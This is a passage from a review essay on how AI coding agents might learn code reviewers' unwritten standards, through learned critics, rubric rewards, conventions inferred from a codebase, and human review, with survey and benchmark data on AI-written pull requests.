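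Wang and colleagues made use of the unlabelled segments by having OpenAI's o3 mark each one for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user, testing too little or drawing a complaint. They trained the critic to predict these features along with the outcome. They measured its predictions by AUC, the probability that the critic ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival. The best scores with real outcomes in the training data were 0.64 and 0.69.

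So people's decisions contain information that a critic trained on test results missed, but the critic predicts those decisions only modestly well. Wang and colleagues argue that survival is the better signal. We can't settle this by comparing the AUC figures, because each is for predicting a different outcome.

They also trained a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

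| Training data | Tasks solved (of 500) |
|---|---|
| None added | 233 |
| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 239 |
| Segments whose code survived in full | 252 |

Training on work that people had kept helped more than training on work chosen at random. The critic recovered only part of that benefit, and a difference of six tasks from the starting model could easily be due to chance. The test again measures T(*y*), so the experiment can't show whether the trained model's code became more acceptable to reviewers.

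Merge decisions also reflect things other than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* found that whether an agent's performance fix was merged varied with the agent's record in that project, how often the project had merged other agents' work, and whether the fix removed or added code. It detected no association with the fix's description, tests or measurements. A reward model trained on such outcomes could predict them well by learning which projects tend to merge agents' work. The study therefore recommends comparing changes within the same project. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, based on manual inspection of 717 pull requests, reports that a rejection may reflect a project's workflow and that a merge may depend on human help.

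### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric gives a model more detail than a single verdict, but someone has to choose the criteria, so part of the case for writing standards down still applies.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a project and write a rubric for each task. Every criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have), and a second model marks it as met or not. The score is:

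S = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

A rubric for the Pydantic task might have two criteria of weight 3, that qualifying fields disappear from the output and that old schemas still work. It might also have a criterion of weight 2 that forbids unrelated edits, and two of weight 1 for documentation and naming. A first version that failed only on old schemas would score 7/10, or 0.7. Raghavendra and colleagues treat 0.7 as acceptable in their analysis, so this version would pass despite the reviewer's objection. With a weighted average, points for minor criteria can make up for a fatal flaw. Making compatibility a requirement for passing would prevent this.

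They used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. With patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the chosen patch passed the tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for a model that judged patches directly. Some patches that passed the tests also got low rubric scores. Of the criteria these patches failed, GPT-5 classed 54% as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix.

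Choosing among finished patches leaves the code writer as it was. To train it, developers can use the rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *PrismaCoder* (2026) does this for code that produces visual output. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training compares each score with the group's average:

Advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

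With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If every answer breaks a standard that the rubric leaves out, comparing the answers doesn't teach the model to follow that standard.

Researchers' rubrics for coding agents do leave such standards out. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write criteria for each issue, covering which files to edit, what to preserve, and whether the agent avoids repeating failed checks and stays within a budget of steps. A maintainer sees the finished change and has little reason to care how many steps it took. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tells its rubric writer not to write separate criteria for duplicated code, formatting, comments or cleanup. This keeps the reward focused on behaviour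 but excludes much of what Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft ask for. A model writes the rubrics in both systems, as it does for Raghavendra and colleagues, so the rubrics include a maintainer's standards only if the model finds them in the project or already knows them.

### Rewards for passing tests and making progress

Many coding agents learn from rewards that involve no reviewer. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), for example, combines a reward for passing every test with partial credit for each failing test that the patch fixes and each passing test that it doesn't break. Such a reward can't distinguish two patches that pass all the same tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping tests as the main reward and using preferences only for secondary goals, preferably once the code runs correctly. In the notation used earlier, the reward could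 be T(*y*) × r(*y*), with r(*y*) positive. Well-styled code that fails the tests would earn nothing, and the learned score would rank the patches that pass. This suits unwritten standards well, because T(*y*) can't distinguish between those patches.

Another option is to reward signs of progress while the agent works. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) gave credit for opening relevant files, editing the right file, running commands successfully, getting good test results and not repeating actions. They trained a model on more than 15,000 examples to predict this credit, and the agent took whichever action the model scored highest.

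On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the guided agent solved 51% and the same kind of agent without guidance solved 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The guided agent took fewer steps, 12.2 on average instead of 15.2, but cost nearly twice as much. More tellingly, the average reward was 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones, so it was almost unrelated to success. Dihan and Khan conclude that good intermediate behaviour is easier to model than a correct result. Reviewers' verdicts are scarcer than rewards for intermediate behaviour, but they at least concern the finished code.

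### Whether outside maintainers accept the results

The strongest evidence for this view would be a review of a trained agent's patches by maintainers who supplied none of the training data and didn't know where the patches came from. None of the training studies described here included such a review. They measured agreement with past decisions, another model's assessments, or success on tests. In METR's comparison, maintainers did review patches by commercial models, but the comparison can't show how much any of those models had learned from reviewers' judgements.

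A direct experiment would train two copies of the same agent, one with tests alone and the other with tests and reviewers' verdicts, and have the same maintainers judge both sets of patches. Using projects that appear in neither set of training data would show whether the agent had learned standards that projects share. Testing whether it had learned one project's own standards would instead require training it on that project's older reviews and having a maintainer who took no part in them judge the new patches.

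## The case for inferring standards from the codebase

The third view is that a model can learn much of what reviewers want by reading a project's code before writing its own, as a competent newcomer would. If the project reviews its changes, the code shows what past reviewers let through. The code is also available in small projects, which may have too few recorded reviews to train a model on.

Existing code is specific to the project, so it can correct a model's general ideas about good style. It also changes with the project. After maintainers rename something everywhere, anyone who reads the code sees the new name, whereas AutoCommenter kept enforcing Google's old advice about imports. A coding agent can also search more of a project than most newcomers have time to read. Some benchmarks already rely on agents doing this, such as FrontierCode, which gives them short prompts.

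### Learning conventions from a project's own code

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) divides coding conventions into laws, which a team states, and mores, which emerge from common practice without anyone stating them. The researchers' system, Naturalize, learns both from the code. It uses a language model, which in 2014 meant a table of probabilities for the next token given the previous four. The researchers trained the model on a single project, so code with a high probability resembles the rest of that project.

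To check a name, Naturalize takes these steps:

1. It collects the short runs of tokens around every use of the name.
2. It searches the project for other names that occur in the same surroundings. These are the candidates.
3. It substitutes each candidate throughout the code in question and scores the result. For code *y* with N tokens, the score is s(*y*) = (1/N) × log P(*y*).
4. It suggests a candidate only if the new score exceeds the old one by a set threshold.

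A Microsoft developer submitted a class with parameters called `res` and `str`. The class worked, but a reviewer said the names conveyed too little, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Suppose the type `QueryResults` is followed elsewhere in the project by the name `queryResults` 40% of the time and by `res` 1% of the time. Changing `res` to `queryResults` after the type then raises the log-probability by log(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7, before the division by N. With a low enough threshold, Naturalize would suggest the change before a reviewer did.

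The threshold also lets the system make no suggestion. The same class had an empty pair of braces, and the team's code was inconsistent about putting a space between such braces. Allamanis and colleagues describe this as a case with no convention to follow.

The researchers tested Naturalize by training it on all but one of a project's files and checking whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. It reached 94% accuracy when it made suggestions for half of the names it could have commented on. For formatting, accuracy was 98%. But this test treats whatever the programmers wrote as correct, so it measures how predictable a project's code is, and the predictable choice may not be the one its reviewers insist on. The researchers also sent 18 renaming patches to five popular projects and report that 14 were accepted, although one passage of the paper gives 12.

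The paper also found that 38% of 169 Microsoft code reviews from 2014 contained feedback about conventions, including 24% with feedback about naming and 9% about formatting. Programmers normally send code for review when they think it is finished, so they had missed or ignored these conventions. By comparison, only 4% of 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects mentioned a change made to follow conventions. Allamanis and colleagues infer that teams correct most violations before merging, though the two samples come from different projects and programmers don't always mention such changes in commit messages.

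Naturalize covers only names and layout. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes later systems of the same kind, including one that learned a complete code formatter from examples. None of these systems would have helped with the Pydantic change, where the objection concerned a public interface. A current language model can read whole files and follow connections between them, so it has a better chance of noticing conventions about design.

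### Inferring preferences from what people left in place

A more general version of the argument comes from research on robots. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent trained on a reward function is indifferent to anything its designer left out. Designers tend to forget preferences that the world already satisfies. But if people have been acting in a place for some time, its present state reflects what they want.

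Their main example is a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Alice has been crossing the room, and the quickest route would break the vase. A robot arrives later and finds the vase intact. Alice must have been walking around it, which suggests that she doesn't want it broken, so the robot should walk around it too. The robot can't tell from the room whether she minds people walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

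Bayes' rule expresses the difference:

odds of a preference after looking = odds before × P(state | preference) ÷ P(state | no preference)

Suppose the vase would survive 99% of the time if Alice cared about it and 10% of the time if she didn't. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact should put the odds that she cares at about 10 to 1. For the carpet, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds don't change.

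Shah and colleagues' algorithm infers the reward function that would best explain the current state. To do this, it has to consider every sequence of past actions that could have produced that state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) says this is feasible only in small grid worlds, and presents a version that uses learned models to simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single state, this version reproduced particular skills of simulated robots.

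Part of this problem is easier for code because most projects keep a history of their changes, so nobody has to simulate the past. If maintainers had kept a data format stable for years, even when breaking it would have made their changes simpler, an agent could infer that they protect the format. This kind of inference is most useful for side effects, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* makes the same argument about robots. An agent that had inferred which side effects matter could focus on avoiding those, rather than avoiding harmless ones too.

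*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such gaps are normal by comparing a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the right behaviour in every possible situation, but according to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), attempts to write one produce something complex and strange. People usually write incomplete contracts and rely on the structure around them, including shared norms, to fill the gaps. For example, a homeowner who hires a plumber to fix a leak doesn't tell the plumber to turn the water back on afterwards.

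A task description is incomplete in the same way. On this account, the writer of a bug report can reasonably leave out that old programs must keep working, because a competent programmer would know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into building AI that can use the surrounding norms to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do. Some of those norms can be found in the codebase, but others exist only in maintainers' heads or in the general customs of programmers.

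### How well agents recover what an issue leaves out

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents can fill such gaps. The benchmark has 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, drawn from 31 Python and Java projects. For each task, the agent receives the original issue and the project's code, but doesn't see the list of implicit requirements that the researchers prepared.

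To decide what to look for, they interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information they need before starting work and the omissions that most often lead to wrong code. From the answers they derived six categories: the purpose and scope of the change, business rules, technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, and the meaning of data. They then built the lists in three steps:

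1. AI agents running GPT-5.4 compared the issue with the project and the merged pull request, and wrote a question and answer for each important point the issue had left open.
2. Another agent checked each pair against the project, the merged code and a separately validated plan, and made sure that it didn't give away the implementation.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining pair.

Tasks had an average of 4.5 implicit requirements. One issue in the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine is that importing tab-separated files removes leading and trailing spaces from values even when the user has turned trimming off. The implicit requirement is that the fix must affect only tab-separated files, not comma-separated ones.

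Three agent frameworks, each with six models, resolved 31.5% of tasks on average, as judged by the project's tests. OpenCode with Kimi K3 did best, at 49.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. It matched the human consensus on 46 of the 50 runs that people also labelled. Depending on the framework and model, agents failed by misunderstanding the requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, by planning badly in 5.5% to 17.8%, and by writing faulty code in 7.4% to 37.4%. Misunderstood requirements and bad planning together accounted for failures in 46.7% of all runs, or about two-thirds of the failures.

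Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck. Their counting rule favours this conclusion somewhat, because an agent that missed a requirement and also wrote a bug counts only under requirements. The researchers also measured how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's record, averaged over the six models:

| Agent | Tasks resolved | Where to edit | How to implement it | Constraints and validation |
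|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32.8% | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 28.5% | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 33.0% | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

All three agents found the right place to edit more often than they worked out what they had to preserve there. For implicit requirements, they did best on purpose and scope and worse on the details of the code. Codex, for example, covered 42.0% of the points about structure and naming. OpenCode covered the least of the plan but resolved slightly more tasks than the others. Some agents may write down less of their reasoning, so coverage is a doubtful measure of what an agent understood.

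The results are mixed on whether models can infer standards from code. Agents often fail to recover unstated requirements even when they have the whole project available. They may be reading the code badly, in which case better models or more careful searching would help. Or the code may not contain the information, since the researchers wrote the requirements while looking at the merged pull request. Listing the requirements that a skilled programmer could have worked out from the old code alone would help separate these explanations. Most of the requirements also concern what the code should do, and tests decide whether an agent succeeds, so the benchmark covers only some of the reasons reviewers reject working code. He et al. came closer to covering those reasons by testing agents on SWE-Gate with the review constraints omitted.

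### Asking instead of guessing

When the code doesn't settle a question, a newcomer can ask someone, but models often don't ask. *AssumptionMiner* cites HumanEvalComm, a benchmark of inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete programming problems, on which models usually write code without asking anything. Other researchers have tried to change this. ClarifyGPT generates several programs for a request and asks a question if they behave differently, and ClarifyCoder trains models to be more likely to ask.

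*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of asking the user. Each of its 480 tasks requires an agent to build a whole program from a short, vague request. There is no existing code to read, so the agent can only ask or guess. To create the requests, the researchers wrote detailed specifications of real open-source projects, then removed most of the detail, reducing the average length from 6,764 tokens to 276. The agent may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user is a language model that can reply only with answers the researchers prepared.

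Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the test cases after recovering 69.6% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 recovered more of them, 73.7%, but passed slightly fewer tests, 37.2%. Experiments with another model, GLM-5.1, on 50 of the smaller tasks show the same weak connection:

| Setup | Hidden requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 questions | 57.9% | 22.9% |
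| Up to 16 questions | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| Up to 24 questions | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| Up to 16 questions, with example tests as files | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Going from 8 questions to 16 helped a lot, but going to 24 did not. The largest gain came from putting example inputs and expected outputs in the agent's workspace as runnable files. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, so Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to being able to check the code immediately. Even when given every hidden answer at the start, four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification. These models had trouble using scattered answers as well as obtaining them.

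This suggests that tests may be the most useful part of an existing codebase, because an agent can run them after each edit. However, they protect old behaviour better than they protect naming or design. The simulated user is also more helpful than a real one in that it has a prepared answer for every hidden requirement, while a maintainer may not have an answer until they see a change.

Another approach is for the model to make choices and then report them. In an example from *AssumptionMiner*, someone asks for code that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven-line answer makes three choices that the request left open. It returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, returns an empty list if there is no such pair, and stops at the first pair it finds. A developer who sees these choices in a list can correct any of them without having to think of the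 right question beforehand.

The study's benchmark has 180 short programming tasks with 676 such assumptions. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 when a match only had to be the right kind of decision, such as one about error handling, and 0.66 when the description had to identify the same decision. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, and people verified only the 109 assumptions from 30 of the tasks. The system was also unreliable at acting on corrections. After a developer's revision, it rewrote only the affected lines, and the result compiled in 83.3% of cases, whereas the code always compiled when a model was asked to edit the whole program.

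These programs average about 11 lines and belong to no larger project, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would report an assumption like "nobody depends on the present schema format". Maintainers would most want to see this kind of assumption in a pull request. A reviewer could read it there in a few seconds, much less time than it would take to find it in the code.

### Old mistakes, habits and new kinds of change

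The most obvious objection is that old code contains mistakes that someone tolerated or overlooked. In METR's human baseline, maintainers refused some code that their own projects had merged, and a model that copied old code faithfully would copy its faults too. Naturalize did this on a small scale when it proposed renaming a variable from `e` to `t` in JUnit, a testing framework for Java, because similar code elsewhere in the project used `t`. The developers refused, saying that their convention was to use `e` consistently. When Allamanis and colleagues showed them the places that had led to the suggestion, the developers changed those to `e`.

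Scattered mistakes have little influence when a model learns from the whole project. Allamanis and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the names in their training code with uninformative ones. Their tool, Naturalize, suggested these names less often than they appeared in the altered code. Even the JUnit mistake was useful, because it exposed an inconsistency that the developers wanted to fix.

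This defence works only for mistakes that are rare or random. If a team adopts a new convention but doesn't update its old code, the old style may remain more common for years, and a model that relies on frequency will keep recommending it. Giving more weight to recent changes would help. But agents now write some of those changes, so a model could also learn habits that reviewers only tolerated in earlier agents' code.

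A second difficulty is that a common pattern is not necessarily a required one. Suppose all 50 functions in a project report errors as plain text. Reviewers may insist on it, or plain text may have been the easiest option every time. The code would look the same in both cases. The code also contains only what people merged, so if a design is absent, readers can't tell from the code whether reviewers rejected it or nobody proposed it.

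Often this won't matter, since reviewers seldom reject code for following a harmless habit. It matters when a task gives good reason to depart from the pattern. Naturalize had a partial safeguard for names, based on the principle that unusual code may deserve an unusual name. With reasonable settings, it proposed replacing only about 20% of the rare names in the test files. For larger decisions, the project's history is better evidence than its current code. If someone broke a pattern and a later change restored it, the maintainers probably care about the pattern.

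This view is hardest to defend when a change has no precedent. The parameter that Pydantic's reviewer proposed, `extras_ser_exclude_if`, was not in the code. A defender could cite the existing option `exclude_if` as a more general precedent. It is also a separate parameter that old code can ignore, so a contributor might reasonably have guessed that maintainers would prefer another one. But Pydantic's version policy supported the opposite guess. When the evidence conflicts like this, an agent would do better to ask the maintainers which design they want, or to state its choice at the top of the pull request, than to rely on either the precedent or the policy.

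## The case for leaving acceptance to human reviewers

Maintainers may decide which design they want only when an agent asks, instead of reporting a standard they already held. Defenders of the fourth view think much of code review works this way. Whoever merges a change has to maintain it, so the decision depends partly on whether the project wants the change and who will fix it when it breaks. If they are right, there is no fixed standard for a model to learn. On this view, models can write changes and comment on them, but people with authority over the project should decide what to merge.

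### Answering for the code

The view is easier to examine if we split the reviewer's verdict into three conditions:

R = Q × O × W

A change is accepted only if the code meets the project's standards, someone will answer for it after the merge, and the project wants the change at all. A reader can judge only the first of these from the code and its surroundings. Suppose two people submit the same patch to part of a project. One is a programmer who has maintained that part for years, and the other is a stranger who never replies to comments. A maintainer could reasonably accept the programmer's patch and refuse the stranger's without finding any fault in the code.

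Projects cared about O long before AI models wrote code. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) cites the Linux kernel, which relies on a "web of trust" and introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Some projects now go much further. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every pull request from outside, according to InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026). R is then 0 for every outsider's patch, whatever it contains, so a model trained on those refusals would learn nothing about how tldraw's developers want code written.

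### What tacit knowledge implies

Even Q may be hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. Experienced reviewers may recognise a poor design in the same way.

If reviewers' knowledge is tacit, that is a good argument against expecting written rules to cover everything, but a much weaker one against learning from examples. Polanyi himself thought that skills nobody can fully describe pass from master to apprentice by example. Developers have also trained software to recognise faces from labelled photographs without first working out how people do it. Tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to train models on reviewers' verdicts.

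Learning acceptance from past verdicts presents two difficulties. First, an apprentice watches the master work and hears the corrections, whereas a record of verdicts may contain little more than the patch and the result. Second, acceptance may differ from recognizing a face, where the right name is the same whoever looks at the photograph. If maintainers settle whether a feature belongs in their project by deciding it, there is no independent fact to learn from the examples. The case for human acceptance therefore rests on the claim that acceptance is partly a decision, which Polanyi's point about experts does not establish.

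### What practitioners ask of AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Most had experience of the problem: 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they took to be largely AI-written. The survey asked what such a pull request needs before they will start a detailed review, and what makes them postpone or skip one. Respondents could choose several answers, and these were among the most common:

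| Needed before a detailed review | Share | Reason to postpone or skip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes automated checks or tests | 66.5% | Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Clear description or intent | 56.9% | Very large and not broken into parts | 51.0% |
| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% | Changes behaviour without adding tests | 51.0% |
| Explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% | Unfamiliar code without context or rationale | 46.4% |

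Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

The answers only partly support the view. A project could write down most of these conditions and check some of them automatically. But many respondents also wanted a person to take responsibility for the code. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay, 55.6% would first ask the contributor to show that they understood the change, while 12.6% would close what looked like unedited AI output. A professional reply to early feedback mattered greatly to 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile mattered greatly to 23.4%.

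Respondents also wanted more explanation when an AI had written the change. Asked about a refactor (a rearrangement of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged) that had passed the automated checks, 52.3% said they were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 19.7% said so if an AI had. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.9% of the same 239 people would block an AI-written change if they could not verify part of it in the time they had, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change.

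In the same paper, 158 respondents said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Their most common explanation, given by 40.5%, was missing project context, such as undocumented constraints and earlier technical decisions. Some of this knowledge is unwritten but not tacit in Polanyi's sense. One respondent complained of having to give AI tools tacit knowledge as context "over and over again", but anything a person can type into a prompt could also go into a context file.

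These figures are self-reported. Respondents answered the question about human authors first, and the question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences in willingness to accept as upper limits on the effect of authorship. They also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Authorship may therefore matter less to reviewers than they report, although accepting a revision in an experiment doesn't commit anyone to maintaining it.

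### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with a title or label such as "slop" or "AI spam", then removed false matches by hand. This left 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed close to that level in June and July. The machine-learning library Transformers and Click, a toolkit for command-line programs, together accounted for 42% of the total.

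Maintainers merged only 11 of the pull requests, which isn't surprising, since someone who labels a contribution as slop has usually decided against it already. The speed of their decisions is more informative. Half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six hours, even though the typical one changed only 37 lines in two files and two-thirds were linked to a reported issue.

Some of the maintainers' reasons were easy to check. They said 42 pull requests failed to build, 67 lacked evidence of testing, 141 broke the project's AI policy and 88 broke its other contribution guidelines. Other reasons depended more on judgement. Maintainers said 122 made no sense to them and 92 were pointless, and for 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated. In 82 cases they cited the author's profile, such as a new account that had opened several pull requests in a short time.

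According to the study's abstract, most of the pull requests were given no reason, but its table of reasons lists only 439 as unexplained. This is the largest group in the table, but only about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests that the researchers could still read. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439, and in the other projects only about one in ten pull requests had no stated reason. The table may be incomplete, because its counts add up to fewer than 1,779 even though a pull request could have several reasons.

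A model would learn little about code from many of these refusals. If a maintainer closes a pull request because of the author's profile, R is 0 but Q could be 1. Developers could exclude such cases from the training data, but only where the maintainer recorded the real reason. Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may give a reason that sounds legitimate when they acted on intuition.

### Reviewing under pressure

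In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026) describes the same pressure at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that he owed every contributor a review, because opening a pull request took substantial effort and showed commitment. He could not keep this up once contributors could produce a pull request with a short prompt. DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests, declines those from fully autonomous agents, and is quicker to close those whose contributors leave comments unanswered or reply with unedited AI output.

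Many of Lamb's complaints concern W. He still sees AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one nobody has, though he says this is also common in human-written work. In one case, different authors submitted a series of patches to make particular subqueries (queries nested inside other queries) work. Each patch added a special case and led to further bugs that produced wrong results, so the maintainers stopped the series and began a general design. After that decision, another special case would be unwelcome even if it worked, and a model couldn't have learned this from reviews of the earlier patches.

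Lamb used to favour newcomers when deciding which pull requests to review first. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he instead gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, past contributors, and established accounts, and to those that other contributors have approved. He admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a track record.

Other large projects report similar pressure. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI-generated work, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and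 burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern.

These percentages are respondents' estimates. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* also defines the category more loosely, as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". Raskin and colleagues found labelled slop in fewer than 1% of projects, but their search could find only what maintainers had labelled. Neither source measures the amount of poor AI-written code that projects receive.

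### How often reviewers agree

If acceptance depends on who is reviewing, a model will learn from verdicts that conflict. For illustration, suppose two reviewers each accept a good patch 68% of the time, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted human patches that their projects had already merged. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both accept or both refuse is:

0.68² + 0.32² = 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56

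If two reviewers each accept 68% of the same good patches, and their decisions are independent, they would agree on only about 56% of those patches. This figure is illustrative, not measured. Without independence, agreement could range from 36%, if they never refuse the same patch, to 100%, if they always refuse the same ones.

Kappa, the measure of agreement used for the CodeRabbit labels, makes the consequence for a learner clearer:

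κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two independent reviewers agreed 56% of the time, the same rate expected by chance, so κ is 0. A model could learn from their verdicts that good patches usually pass, but it could not learn from one reviewer's verdicts which good patches the other would refuse.

Two studies of related tasks found low agreement between people. In *VeeReview* (2026), people labelled how pull requests by AI agents paired building work with checks on that work. Their overall kappa was 0.154, below the study's minimum of 0.61. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five expert reviewers judged whether 18 findings about a specification and its code were genuine. They were unanimous on six, and kappa was 0.13. Their disagreements included which behaviour the specification should keep, which depends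 partly on the project's goals.

Agreement was much higher when people had a written rule to apply. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automated checks correctly expressed projects' written rules. They agreed on 94% of them (kappa = 0.72).

Defenders of human acceptance would expect this contrast, but the samples were small and the tasks differed in other ways. People may have disagreed in *VeeReview* because the labelling scheme was hard to apply. The argument from inconsistency still lacks its most important measurement, because none of the three studies tested whether two maintainers would make the same decision about merging a change.

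### Averaging verdicts and screening changes

Supporters of training can reply that noisy verdicts are still informative when averaged. If each reviewer independently has the same 68% chance of accepting a good patch, a majority of three would accept it 76% of the time, and a majority of nine 87%. A model trained on many single verdicts can average over similar patches, so projects wouldn't need nine reviewers for each one.

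However, this takes a lot of data. Estimating a 68% acceptance rate to within five percentage points requires about 330 verdicts on comparable changes, more than many small projects have. Averaging also removes only random variation, so where maintainers consistently disagree, the model still learns a compromise, as it does from preference pairs pooled across projects with opposite habits.

A more modest proposal is for models to handle routine objections before a person looks at the change. Raskin and colleagues suggest that projects could partly automate checks for build failures, missing evidence of testing, policy violations, and work on issues already assigned to someone else. Maintainers gave such reasons 366 times in the slop study, compared with 331 times for changes that seemed pointless, made no sense or looked AI-generated. If a tool caught the routine problems, maintainers would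 have more time to consider whether they wanted a change and who would maintain it. Carter reports that 77% of maintainers already use AI tools to summarise code, find bugs or scan for security problems.

In practice, screening by a coding agent can turn into acceptance. Lamb says that maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests because an agent did, and that code quality has suffered. He now tries to check approved changes before anyone merges them. In one case, the revisions he requested cut a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191.

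Reviewers' limited time is also a reason not to leave every decision to people. Overloaded maintainers fall back on crude rules, such as limiting open pull requests, favouring older accounts, or closing whatever looks AI-generated. These rules save time, but they involve little of the careful judgement that makes human review valuable. A model that captures a project's standards only imperfectly might still be better than account age at choosing which changes deserve a maintainer's attention. A fair test would compare the model with these rules as well as with careful human review.

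### Standards that change

Standards may shift as machines write more code. Rahman and colleagues argue that a fluent description is no longer good evidence that the contributor understands a change, so reviewers give more weight to behaviour that is harder to produce without understanding, such as a sensible reply to criticism. Lamb now treats newcomers differently too, so a model trained on which pull requests he used to review first would predict his current choices badly, even if the patches were identical.

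Attitudes can also become more favourable to AI-written work. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, described the project as overwhelmed by AI slop in its vulnerability reports, and in January 2026 he stopped paying for vulnerability reports. By April, according to Help Net Security, he said the slop had stopped and curl was receiving more and more very good reports, almost all produced with AI help. Better tools could explain the change, and so could the end of the payments. These were security reports, not pull requests, but they show how quickly what a model learns from past decisions can go out of date. A model trained on Stenberg's refusals from 2025 might have learned to reject the kind of AI-assisted report he welcomed the following spring.

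## Do models comply once a requirement is stated?

The four views differ partly over why models break unwritten standards. If a model follows a reviewer's requirement once it is stated, the model lacked only information, which a project can supply by writing the requirement down or helping the model find it in the code. If the model still breaks the requirement, it also lacks some ability or training that a longer context file won't provide. The question matters less to supporters of human acceptance, because nobody can state beforehand a requirement that a maintainer forms only on seeing the change.

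SWE-Gate, which He and colleagues released in September 2026, tests compliance by giving a model the same tasks with and without the requirement.

### How SWE-Gate builds a task

SWE-Gate has 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. Its requirements come from real reviews, but the tasks are artificial. He and colleagues had a language model split the review comments on merged pull requests into single requests, using only what the reviewer had written. Fixed rules then removed requests about workflow, formatting, naming or typing errors, requests about only documentation or tests, and requests too vague to verify. A model then kept a request only if it added something to the reported issue, a test could check it separately, and a programmer could plausibly fix the issue while violating it.

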